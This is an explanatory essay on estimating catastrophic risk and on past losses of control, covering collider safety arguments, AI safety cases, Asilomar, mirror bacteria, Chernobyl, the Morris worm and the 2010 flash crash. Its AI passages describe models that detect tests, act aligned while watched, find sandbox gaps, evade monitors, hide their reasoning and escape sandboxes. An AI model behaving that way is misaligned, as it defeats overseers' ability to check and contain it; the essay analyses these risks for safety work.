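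Critics also worry that the method could make anything look dangerous, since nobody can be certain that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do this, so holding on to it is just as likely to cause the disaster, and the two risks cancel out. This works for pencils, but somebody must first judge which dangers are plausible. Physicists had described ways for a collider to destroy the Earth, so the risks of running it and of leaving it switched off did not obviously cancel.

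They also applied the method to their own paper. Even if there were a 90 per cent chance that they were wrong, so readers should take reports at face value, the figure of one in a billion would still rise to about one in ten million.

Any safety argument might be flawed, but a second argument that does not depend on the first can reduce the remaining doubt. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of a flaw, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Giddings and Mangano built their case on black holes this way, so that the evidence from dense stars would be needed only if black holes neither evaporated nor kept an electric charge.

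It is hard to know whether checks are independent. Johnson describes a magnet for the LHC that burst during a test in 2007 because its designers had miscalculated a simple balance of forces. Four engineering reviews between 1998 and 2002 had missed the error. If the reviews were independent and each had a one in ten chance of missing it, all four would miss it only once in 10,000 times. More likely, the reviewers shared an assumption or trusted one another's work. To avoid this, Ord and colleagues recommend that different people repeat the calculations, that others work from different theories, and that a "red team" try to show that the danger is real.

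### Safety cases for AI

In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, companies write safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The AI company Anthropic published sketches of safety cases for AI in 2024. It thought a full safety case should ideally give an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe, but that a mathematical guarantee was probably out of reach. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compared AI safety cases with practice in these industries and found significant limitations in those about alignment, which means getting a model to act as its developers intend.

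On 28 September 2026, after several incidents with its agents, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document the safety of their most advanced models before continuing to train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because each gain in capability brings new and complex behaviour. According to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express, the guidelines cover only this stage of training, not how staff or customers use a finished model.

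The proposed safety case calls for developers to train the model not to cheat, contain it in a secure sandbox, and monitor what it does. If each protection fails one time in a hundred, independently of the others, all three will fail together only one time in a million. But a single cause could defeat them all. A model that recognises when it is being tested might behave well during tests of its alignment, and the same skill might help it find gaps in the sandbox and avoid the monitor. If this happened in one training run in a thousand, the risk of all three failing would be at least one in a thousand, however good each protection looked by itself.

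In July 2026, OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that its staff had seen new kinds of failure in a model built for long tasks, which tests before its internal release had not caught. It paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring. As with Castle Bravo, experts had left something important out of their analysis of a system. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi raised a related worry about safety cases that work through a list of known risks. He welcomed OpenAI's guidelines but did not think that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

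Even if the safety argument for a collider was flawed, the chance of disaster could reasonably be tiny, because established physics gave other reasons to expect safety. There is no such theory for AI agents, and some have already left their sandboxes. In an invented example, a safety case puts the chance of an escape at one in a million, but has a one in ten chance of being flawed. If a flaw means a one in a hundred chance of escape, the overall chance of escape is about one in a thousand. This is why a very low number in an AI safety case would deserve little trust.

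AI developers have one advantage over the physicists. Ord and colleagues suggest checking a risk estimate against smaller, more common accidents. A collider offers no small disasters to count, but AI agents often misbehave in minor ways, so a developer can compare how often this happens with the rate predicted in the safety case. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November 2026 the company had introduced safety cases, cut its training systems off from the live internet, and set teams of its strongest models to try to break out. Such tests can reveal gaps in containment, but a future model may find gaps that today's models miss.

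OpenAI's guidelines also include a form of red team. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* reports that someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must respond, and any senior leader reviewing the case can veto the run. This is close to what Ord and colleagues recommended, except that everyone involved works for the company.

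The dissent is useful only if its author feels free to write it. Three safety researchers fired by OpenAI, one of whom had co-led its safety case programme, wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their firing had made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is their side of a dispute, and they acknowledge that other accounts are circulating.

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations for the first phase of an embedded evaluation programme, in which assessors can use some of the same internal resources as OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi argues that this falls short of an earlier promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. One of the four, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months and will publish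 two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable.

Apollo plans to test four claims: that training did not reward models for undermining their developers, that demanding tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. The second and third claims depend partly on the fourth. If a model can hide its reasoning, attempts could go unnoticed, so finding none in tests or internal use would not show that there were none.

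## Recombinant DNA and the experiments that tested the fear

Unlike the physicists of 1945, the biologists who worried about gene splicing could build a weakened version of the thing they feared, give it to animals and see what happened. They published results in 1979, eight years after the first warning, and for part of that time they stopped the experiments that worried them most.

A bacterium keeps most of its genes on a chromosome, but many bacteria also carry small loops of DNA called plasmids. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* explains how researchers use plasmids to copy a gene from another species. They use a restriction enzyme, a protein that cuts DNA only at a particular sequence, to cut open the plasmids and to cut DNA from a fly, a frog or a person. When they mix the two, some of the plasmids close up again with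 a piece of foreign DNA inside. The result is called recombinant DNA. The researchers put it into bacteria, which copy the foreign gene along with their own each time they divide.

In October 1971 David Jackson, who worked in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, joined the DNA of a monkey virus called SV40 to a bacterial plasmid. Nobody had combined DNA from two unrelated species before, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025). In 1972 Janet Mertz and Ronald Davis, also at Stanford, found a much easier method. An enzyme called EcoRI leaves "sticky" ends on the DNA it cuts, so any two pieces cut with it join readily. In March 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer used EcoRI to combine plasmids that make bacteria resistant to antibiotics, and the gut bacterium *E. coli* copied the combined plasmids. By October they and John Morrow, one of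 Berg's students, had done the same with frog DNA.

### A tumour virus in a gut bacterium

The alarm began with a plan by Mertz, a graduate student in Berg's laboratory, to put SV40 genes into *E. coli* so that the bacteria would copy them for cancer research. In June 1971 she described the plan at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Time's *Shaping Life In the Lab* reported that SV40 seemed harmless in monkeys but caused tumours in mice and hamsters and had made human cells cancerous in test tubes. Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition".

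For the experiment to start an epidemic of cancer, several things would have had to happen in turn:

1. Bacteria carrying SV40 genes get out of the laboratory and into somebody's gut.
2. They survive there, or pass the genes to other gut bacteria that do.
3. The viral genes get out of the bacteria and into human cells.
4. They turn some of those cells cancerous.
5. The bacteria spread to other people, and each carrier passes them on to more than one new carrier on average.

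The last step is that k exceeds 1. Cancer can take years to appear, so the bacteria might have spread widely before anyone noticed. Time's *Doomsday* described the fear as a "slow-ticking cancer time bomb" in the gut.

There was already some evidence about the fourth step. Manufacturers had grown early polio vaccine in monkey kidney cells, and some batches contained live SV40. In January 1973 Berg and others held a meeting on tumour viruses at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. The experts there found no sign of more cancer among the several million people who had received contaminated vaccine. This was reassuring, but gut bacteria carrying the viral genes could expose people to them for much longer than a few doses of vaccine had. Berg also had his laboratory staff tested, and all of them had antibodies to SV40. Ordinary laboratory practice had probably failed to contain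 the virus, although the vaccine might explain some of the results.

Accounts differ on who stopped Mertz's experiment. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), a history by a former director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), says that Berg consulted colleagues and told his co-workers in the autumn of 1971 that they should postpone it. Yi writes that Berg at first saw no real danger, and that Mertz herself told him she would not go on. In 1972 she made SV40 hybrids that could in theory have multiplied in bacteria, but destroyed them in a steam steriliser without testing whether they would.

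The experiments of 1973 showed that others could now do what Mertz had not done. After Boyer described his work at a conference that June, the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. The Academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria a new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second would splice DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses into DNA that could copy itself. The signatories had no evidence that either kind had harmed anyone, and no power to enforce the pause. But Berg later wrote in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004), an essay for the Nobel Prize website, that scientists observed it universally.

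### Three and a half days at Asilomar

About 150 scientists, some 60 of them from outside the United States, met at Asilomar in February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause. Berg chose whom to invite. Sixteen reporters also attended, on condition that they published nothing until the meeting was over.

The scientists had to rank the dangers of experiments that nobody had done, and the experiments most likely to give them answers were on hold. Many of the scientists also knew little about infectious disease. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, asked the members of one panel to raise their hands if they had handled germs that could cause one. They sheepishly admitted that they had too little experience. Anderson and his colleague William Smith presented evidence that K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that laboratories had grown since the 1920s, was unlikely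 to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. Fredrickson thinks the meeting moved too fast for people to take in such findings.

James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted to end the pause without detailed restrictions. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, wrote a minority report alone. He wanted scientists to wait for safer gene carriers before splicing DNA from animal viruses, and then to do it only in laboratories with suitable protection.

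Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, promoted the idea of biological containment, which made agreement easier. Scientists could disable the bacteria so that they could not survive outside the laboratory, instead of relying only on walls and filters.

On the third evening, lawyers told the scientists that injured people could sue them and that the government would insist on a say. Fredrickson believes this made them more determined to settle the matter themselves. The next morning an overwhelming majority voted for Brenner's wording: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Only four or five people opposed the final statement, including the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, Watson, and Cohen, who protested that he could not support something without seeing the wording. The next day an NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules.

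### Rules for the laboratory, and for the city

The NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines assigned each kind of experiment a level of physical containment, from P1 to P4, and a level of biological containment, from EK1 to EK3. They also banned some experiments.

| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | The practices of an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Safety cabinets for some operations |
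| P3 | Air that flows inward through the whole laboratory |
| P4 | Airtight cabinets that scientists reach into through gloves |
| EK1 | *E. coli* K-12 with approved plasmids or bacterial viruses |
| EK2 | K-12 disabled further, for example so that it needs nutrients rare in nature and dies in sunlight or bile |
| EK3 | An EK2 system whose weakness tests in animals have confirmed |

A strain qualified for EK2 only if no more than about one bacterium in 100 million could survive under natural conditions. A litre of dense culture can hold a trillion bacteria, so spilling a litre might still leave 10,000 survivors. Disabling the bacteria reduces the number that could start an outbreak, but it prevents an outbreak only if the survivors, and any bacteria that take up their genes, fail to multiply.

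The biologist Robert Sinsheimer doubted that any of this would be enough. *Summary of the Proposed Guidelines for Research on Recombinant DNA Molecules* contains his warning that the carriers of spliced genes would escape, and that nobody could stop them the way a government can stop DDT production. In the same document, the philosopher Daniel Callahan argued that scientists had no moral duty to do this research but had a duty not to cause harm, so uncertainty was a reason for caution. Sinsheimer also feared that splicing would break natural barriers between species. Others replied that bacteria in the gut and in dead bodies are already constantly exposed to human DNA and might sometimes take it up.

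In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings on the recombinant DNA research planned at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It called for a six-month halt to all P3 and P4 research there while a board of residents studied the problem. The board included a nurse, an engineer, a social worker and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business, and according to Talbot none of its members knew anything about recombinant DNA when they started. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions. The council agreed in February 1977.

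The guidelines bound only laboratories that received federal money. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA by the end of 1977, some of which would have covered private companies as well, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. Yi notes that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were subject to the guidelines, broke them while racing to clone the gene for insulin.

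### Feeding tumour-virus genes to mice

In June 1977 experts met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. They based this on what they knew about the strain. But nobody had yet put a live tumour virus's genes into gut bacteria, which was the experiment Pollack feared.

In an experiment published in *Science* in 1979, Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin, Mark Israel, Hardy Chan and colleagues at the NIH replaced SV40 with polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily and can cause tumours in rodents. Infected mice make antibodies, so a blood test could reveal even a mild infection. Working under P4 conditions, the team inserted the virus's complete DNA into plasmids, and separately into lambda, a virus that infects bacteria. They grew both in weakened K-12, then fed the products to mice or injected the mice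 with them.

The results mean little without knowing how easily polyoma infects mice in other forms. Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979), in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, measured this with bare DNA from the virus:

| Given to mice | Result |
|---|---|
| Whole virus, injected | Infection, at a dose 10,000 to 100,000 times smaller than with bare DNA |
| Bare viral DNA, injected | Infection, at an average dose of 0.0001 to 0.001 micrograms |
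| Bare viral DNA, fed in microgram amounts | No infection |

A copy of the virus's DNA weighs about 6 × 10⁻¹² micrograms, so the infective dose by injection was roughly 20 million to 200 million copies. The mice that ate the DNA swallowed at least a thousand times that dose and stayed healthy. Eating the DNA is therefore a very inefficient route to infection, whatever happens to the DNA in the gut.

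The spliced bacteria were safer still. Mice did not become infected when they ate live bacteria carrying the viral DNA in plasmids, or even when the researchers injected them with the bacteria. The virus's DNA is normally a closed circle. The researchers had to cut the circle open to splice it into a plasmid, and a mouse cell cannot easily restore it from a single copy.

The exception was lambda carrying two complete copies of the viral DNA end to end. When the researchers injected it, some mice became infected, though far less easily than with the virus itself. Two adjacent copies can exchange pieces and release an intact circle of viral DNA. A spliced product could therefore still deliver a working tumour virus, but only if it had this unusual arrangement of genes and was injected, bypassing the gut.

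The studies tested whether viral genes could move from bacteria into an animal's cells, the third step of the feared sequence. They used a virus well suited to its host and huge numbers of bacteria, both of which favoured infection. They did not test whether a tougher strain of *E. coli* could settle in the gut for years, or whether the bacteria would spread between animals. They also provided little evidence about toxin genes, which might do harm without leaving the bacterium. The studies could also have missed rare infections, because even if none of 100 animals becomes infected, the true rate could be as high as 3 per cent.

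The NIH had already relaxed its rules by the time these papers appeared. In December 1978, after the Falmouth meeting and a long public consultation, it lowered the containment levels for most experiments and exempted the least worrying kinds. It also brought more outsiders into its decisions. The committee that oversaw the guidelines had begun with 14 scientists, and now had 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about fields such as law, ethics or public health. The NIH then changed the rules about every three months, mostly to loosen them. Talbot writes that NIH-supported experiments on risk formed part of the scientific case for these changes. But the NIH also funded much of the research it was regulating, and its own staff ran the polyoma tests, so this evidence was less independent than it might have been.

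### Whether the pause was necessary

By 2004, according to Berg, scientists had carried out hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments with no documented harm to public health. He concluded that the people who had seen no risk in 1975 were right. If 300 million experiments had passed without a disaster, the chance of a disaster in any one experiment would probably be below one in 100 million, at least for the kinds already done. Biologists had also learned that genes sometimes move between species in nature, so, as in the cosmic-ray argument for colliders, something similar to the experiments had long been happening naturally. An influenza strain that did escape human control in 1977, probably from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, involved no spliced genes.

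The clean record could also mean that the precautions worked. This is hard to believe for most experiments, because the strictest rules lasted only a few years and nearly all the work was done later under looser ones. It is more plausible for the few kinds that remained restricted, such as splicing in genes for very powerful toxins, where nobody knows what would have happened without the rules. Fredrickson argues that later safety should not count in judging the Asilomar meeting, since the participants could not have known about it. That is fair to them, but people who use Asilomar as a guide to new technologies need to know that the danger probably did not exist.

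Other critics think the scientists kept control by narrowing the question. At Asilomar they discussed accidents, but not biological weapons, the genetic alteration of people or who would profit. *Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025), published for the fiftieth anniversary, argues that the meeting's real legacy is the idea that scientists should govern themselves. Science for the People, a group of radical scientists, objected at the time in an open letter to the meeting, saying that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the field alone. The participants never formally discussed the letter. Two years later, the group's *Dealing With Experts* cited the Green Revolution, whose high-yield crops it said had not fed the hungry, as a reason to doubt promises about engineered plants.

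Berg answered that the other issues were still far off, and that the participants first had to deal with the danger they had raised themselves. But he also wrote that they did not want to leave "the rules for conducting the research to be set by others". This supports the critics' account of the scientists' motives, though it does not show that the scientists misjudged the danger. Yi adds that commercial interests were already present. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, three months before the meeting, and Berg knew about it. The claim that the scientists acted purely against their own interests therefore needs qualifying, though Berg had reservations about the patent.

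All three views may be partly right. The danger was probably small, but nobody could have been sure of that in 1974. The people best able to judge it also had reasons to keep the discussion technical. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) recounts that Berg was reluctant to say whether he regretted raising the alarm.

Asilomar has since become a model for people worried about AI. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compared it with efforts to make AI safe. Grace interviewed Berg and David Baltimore, another organiser. MIRI's *New report* (2015) explains that she wanted to check whether scientists had spotted a danger in advance and acted to reduce it. They did act before any accident, but not long before the technology arrived, since Mertz was already preparing her experiment when Pollack telephoned. Berg doubted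 that the model would work again for disputes in which people had money at stake or had already taken sides, and both are true of AI.

### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about mirror bacteria, which nobody had yet built. Many molecules of life come in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of hands, and living things use only one form of each, such as left-handed amino acids in proteins and right-handed sugars in DNA. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the reversed forms. Chemists can already make some of these molecules, but the scientists estimated that building a whole bacterium was at least a decade away. One of them, Kate Adamala, had worked towards a mirror cell and had stopped.

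Their argument depends on the fact that biological molecules recognise each other by shape. The immune system detects many bacteria with receptors that fit particular molecules, and cuts up foreign proteins with enzymes that would work poorly on reversed ones. Viruses that kill bacteria probably could not infect mirror bacteria, and microscopic predators might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria might then multiply in people, animals and plants with little to stop them. In the terms used for other runaway processes, the warning is that much of what normally keeps a bacterium's k below 1 would be missing.

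The main doubt is whether mirror bacteria could find enough to eat, because most food in nature would have the wrong handedness for them. But some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no handedness, and ordinary bacteria can grow on them. Researchers might also give a mirror bacterium the enzymes to use ordinary sugars. Nobody knows how fast mirror bacteria would grow in an animal or soil.

The polyoma researchers could answer their question because they already knew how the natural virus behaved, had a weakened bacterium to carry its genes, and had good reason to expect the combination to be less infectious than the virus alone. To test a mirror bacterium the same way, somebody would first have to build one, and it might have no natural enemies if it escaped. A version too weak to survive outside the laboratory would be safer, but its failure to spread would not show that a stronger one would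 also fail. Knowing how to build the weak version would also help others make the stronger one. Scientists can test single mirror proteins without making anything that reproduces, but while these tests can show whether an immune system detects a molecule, they can't show whether a whole organism would spread.

"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" therefore recommended that nobody create a mirror organism unless strong evidence emerges that it would be safe. It did not recommend stopping work on individual mirror molecules, which can make longer-lasting drugs because the body's enzymes break them down slowly. Much of the debate since then, including at conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025, has been about where between a molecule and a cell research should stop. The mirror ribosome is a difficult case. Ribosomes build proteins in every cell, and a mirror version would let chemists make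 long mirror proteins much more easily, but it would also be one of the most important parts of a mirror bacterium.

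## Cases in which control was lost

People have lost control of a chain reaction, a computer program, a virus, a population of bees and a stock market. In each case, investigators had enough evidence to work out roughly what kept it going and what, if anything, stopped it.

### Chernobyl, 1986

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, used graphite to slow neutrons down, because slow neutrons split uranium more readily. Water flowing through the fuel channels carried off heat and absorbed some neutrons. Steam is much less dense than water and absorbs fewer neutrons, so k rose when more of the water boiled. The extra fissions made more heat, which boiled more water. Engineers call the steam bubbles voids, and the void coefficient measures how a given change in steam content affects the chain reaction. At Chernobyl it was positive. In most Western reactors the water also slows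 the neutrons, so boiling lowers k.

Hotter fuel, by contrast, slows the reaction. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Chernobyl*, this effect was stronger than the steam effect at normal power, but weaker below about 20 per cent of full power, where the reactor became prone to sudden surges. The steam effect could be large. According to *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a review by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, losing all the water with well-used fuel would have raised k by 0.02 to 0.025, four to five times the rise needed for prompt criticality.

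On 25 April the operators were preparing to test whether a turbine spinning down after a power cut could briefly run the cooling pumps. The grid controller in Kiev asked them to wait, so the reactor ran at half power for most of the day. Just after midnight its power dropped almost to zero. Xenon-135, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, was accumulating in the core, and the operators withdrew nearly all the control rods to overcome it. This raised the reactor's output to only 200 megawatts of heat instead of the planned 700, but they went ahead with the test.

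The control rods still in the core were equivalent to about eight fully inserted rods, and the rules required a shutdown if that number fell to 15. The operators probably did not know the number. The computer that calculated it was 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce each result.

| Time on 26 April | Event |
|---|---|
| 01:23:04 | The test begins, and four of the eight pumps start to slow down |
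| 01:23:40 | An engineer presses the emergency shutdown button, for reasons nobody has established |
| 01:23:43 | Alarms signal a dangerously fast rise in power |
| 01:23:47 | Steam pressure rises sharply |
| 01:23:49 | An alarm signals a burst fuel channel |
| 01:24 | The operating log records severe shocks and rods stuck partway down |

Pressing the button probably made things worse. Each rod had a length of graphite hanging below the part that absorbed neutrons, with water beneath the graphite when the rod was fully out. As the rods came down, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core, and k rose there before the absorbing part arrived. Full insertion would have taken 18 seconds, but the bursting channels jammed the rods about halfway.

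A Soviet institute compared 13 proposed causes with the recorded data and found that only the effect of the rods matched the data. The IAEA advisers thought the rods were probably decisive but accepted that nobody might ever know what started the surge. Engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had found the flaw in 1983. The chief designer told the other plants about it and promised changes but made none, apparently because many people believed the dangerous conditions would never occur.

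In 1986 Soviet officials blamed the operators almost entirely, and the advisers largely accepted this. Six years later the advisers put more weight on the design, partly because some of the alleged violations, such as running below 700 megawatts, had broken no rule. But they still criticised the operators for changing the test on the spot.

The chain reaction ended when the explosion wrecked the core, much as a bomb's reaction ends when the bomb flies apart. The fuel burned for more than ten days while helicopters dropped sand, clay and lead on it, according to La Nación's *A 40 años de la explosión nuclear que consternó al mundo* (2026). An IAEA background document reports that 134 workers developed acute radiation sickness and 28 of them died of it. About 115,000 people were evacuated in 1986, according to *The Chernobyl accident*, a summary by UNSCEAR, the UN's scientific committee on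 radiation.

Estimates of Chernobyl's eventual death toll range from 4,000, in a 2005 UN report, to about 100,000, from Greenpeace. They differ so much because most of the predicted cancers are among the many people who received small doses, and nobody can tell those cancers from ordinary ones. Containing the remains has also proved difficult. In February 2025 a drone damaged the steel arch over the ruined reactor, and the IAEA concluded that the arch could no longer do its main job of holding in radioactive material (Sadler, 2026, *Chernobyl Drone Attacks Gamble With Safety of Millions, UNDP Warns*).

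### The Morris worm, 1988

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the internet. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) explains that the program broke in through flaws in the machines' software, and that each copy then looked for more machines to infect.

Morris had tried to limit how many copies would run on one machine, but the limit was too weak. The program kept reinfecting the same computers until the copies left little capacity for anything else. If it had spread as quietly as he seems to have intended, people might have taken much longer to notice it.

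Programmers at several universities took the program apart, found the flaws it used and sent out fixes, while others disconnected their machines. Disconnecting stopped new infections but cut people off from the fixes. That same night, a friend of Morris anonymously posted advice on stopping the program, but the disruption delayed the message until it was of little use. *The internet worm*, an analysis of the attack, found that the program had invaded several thousand machines and seriously disrupted service for several days, but had damaged no files.

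Many accounts give a more exact figure. Bad.Technology's *Morris Worm 1988* says the worm infected an estimated 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the internet. The programmer Paul Graham, a friend of Morris, later wrote that he was there when people came up with this number. Someone guessed that the internet had about 60,000 computers, and that the worm might have infected ten per cent of them. The total was reasonable, since *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989) also gives 60,000. But the ten per cent was a guess, so the evidence supports no figure more precise than "several thousand".

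### The influenza of 1977

The H1N1 type of influenza disappeared from people in 1957, when another type replaced it. It reappeared in north-eastern China in May 1977, reached the Soviet Union by November, and spread from there around the world. *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century* describes the illness as generally mild and almost confined to people under 25, who had grown up without H1N1 and had no immunity to it.

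The 1977 influenza virus was almost identical to strains from 1950. Influenza changes constantly as it passes from person to person, so 27 years of unnoticed spread should have altered it a great deal. It is also unlikely to have lain dormant in somebody's body, because nobody has found a dormant stage in influenza. The best remaining explanation is that someone had kept it in a freezer. *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences* concludes that it then escaped through a laboratory accident or a live-vaccine trial, about a year before anyone detected it.

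There is some evidence for a vaccine trial. Many, but not all, samples of the virus were sensitive to temperature, which *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* describes as typical of the weakened viruses in live vaccines. In April 1976, experts meeting at the World Health Organization (WHO) urged extreme caution with live vaccines made from a different H1N1 strain, found that year in New Jersey. They were responding to plans by researchers outside Western Europe, according to *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*. The warning shows that such vaccines were under discussion, but not that anyone made one from a 1950 strain.

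*The Modes of Evolutionary Emergence of Primal and Late Pandemic Influenza Virus* disputes that a laboratory must have been responsible. One of the virus's genes more closely resembles a strain from 1947, so the virus may be a mixture that arose naturally or in a laboratory. The paper also argues that a laboratory responsible for the release would have admitted it by now. But a laboratory would have strong reasons to keep quiet, and a natural mixture would not explain how genes from the 1940s survived almost unchanged until 1977. Frozen storage is therefore well supported as an explanation, but nobody has confirmed who stored the virus or how it got out.

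No public-health measure ended the spread of the 1977 influenza virus. Its descendants circulated until 2009, when a new pandemic strain displaced them. Estimates of the death toll vary widely.

### African honeybees in Brazil

In 1956 the geneticist Warwick Kerr brought African honeybee queens to a research station in the state of São Paulo. The Brazilian government wanted a bee that would make more honey in the tropics, and Kerr planned to breed one by crossing the African bees with European ones. According to the official account, as given in *Engaging indigenous and academic knowledge on bees in the Amazon*, a local beekeeper removed the screens that kept the queens inside their hives in October 1957, and 26 queens left with small swarms.

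The escaped bees interbred with European bees. The hybrids reproduced faster than European bees, swarmed more often and were less choosy about where they nested. By 1986 they had spread to the Mexican state of Chiapas, some 6,400 kilometres away, at an average of about 220 kilometres a year. According to *Reexamination of honey bee Africanization in Mexico*, they now live from the central and southern United States to northern Argentina.

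Beekeepers and local agencies tried to preserve European bees in the American tropics but failed. The hybrids defend their nests much more fiercely, and *Clinical complications in envenoming by Apis honeybee stings* reports that they sting people four to ten times as often, frequently in groups. Many beekeepers moved their hives to remote places. But the hybrids also survive better and produce more honey in the tropics, as Kerr had hoped, so beekeepers who had adapted to them had less reason to want them gone.

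### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

Shares were already falling on the afternoon of 6 May 2010 when an investment firm began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. It used a program that sold contracts at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* describes the feedback loop that followed. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, first bought the contracts and then resold them, largely to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster, even though few other investors wanted to buy.

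By a rough calculation, growth would run away if each contract the program sold led other traders to exchange more than about 11 contracts in the next minute. Nine per cent of that volume would be more than one contract, so k would be above 1.

At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Traders could enter or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange did not execute any orders (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). Buyers returned, and prices stabilised when trading resumed. The program kept selling until 2:51, but by then the market was rising.

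The pause did not cover individual shares, and some briefly traded for a penny or for $100,000. Most share prices recovered within about half an hour, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

Regulators at first found no sign of manipulation, according to a newspaper report quoted by Mother Jones (2010). But in 2015 US authorities charged a trader in London, Navinder Sarao, with placing large false orders on that day and others. He pleaded guilty the following year, though experts disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.

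### Why some losses were permanent

| Case | What ran away | What fed it | How long control was lost | What stopped it | Main harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl | A nuclear chain reaction | Steam, and probably the shutdown rods | Seconds for the reaction, over ten days for the fire | The explosion destroyed the core | 28 deaths from radiation sickness, about 115,000 people evacuated, a disputed number of cancers |
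| Morris worm | A self-copying program | Copies infecting new machines, and a weak limit on their number | A few days | People disconnected and repaired the machines | Several thousand computers disrupted |
| 1977 influenza | A virus | Young people with no immunity | About 32 years | Another influenza strain displaced it | Mostly mild illness, an uncertain number of deaths |
| African honeybees | A breeding population | Fast reproduction in a suitable climate | Since 1957 | Nothing has | More stings, upheaval in beekeeping |
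| 2010 crash | Automated selling | Selling tied to trading volume | Minutes | A five-second automatic pause | Temporary falls in price, thousands of cancelled trades |

The spread of African bees was the slowest of these processes and the hardest to reverse. Beekeepers in Mexico had almost three decades' warning but could not keep the bees out. The market crash was over in minutes and did little lasting damage. At Chernobyl, only nine seconds passed between the press of the button and the alarm for a burst channel. That was too little time for anyone to work out what was wrong, and only a mechanism already in place can help in so short a time.

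Such a mechanism also has to work in the conditions that call for it, as the exchange's pause did. Chernobyl's emergency shutdown system was slow, and with nearly all the rods withdrawn, it added to the reaction it was supposed to stop. A mechanism that has worked once may still fail later. An official committee praised the exchange's pause but warned that five seconds might be too short if major news broke during a crash, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

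Whether a loss of control was permanent depended largely on whether the thing could copy itself and who controlled the places where it could live. A chain reaction cannot continue outside its fuel. The worm could copy itself only onto computers, whose owners could unplug them and repair the flaws it used. The influenza virus lived in people and the bees nested in the wild, so nobody could shut down their surroundings. An AI system that copied itself would also need computers, but it might find new flaws after people had repaired the old ones.

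Even after something that copies itself escapes, people have sometimes contained it by acting while they could still find every copy. In 1978 smallpox infected a woman who worked above a virus laboratory in Birmingham, England. She died, and her mother caught a mild case, but health workers isolated and vaccinated their contacts, and the outbreak ended. It helped that smallpox spreads more slowly than influenza, that its symptoms are easy to recognise, and that doctors already had a vaccine. In 2005 laboratories in 18 countries mistakenly received samples of H2N2 influenza, a type that had not circulated since 1968. Health authorities knew who had the samples and told the laboratories to destroy them.

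### Whether such accidents are inevitable

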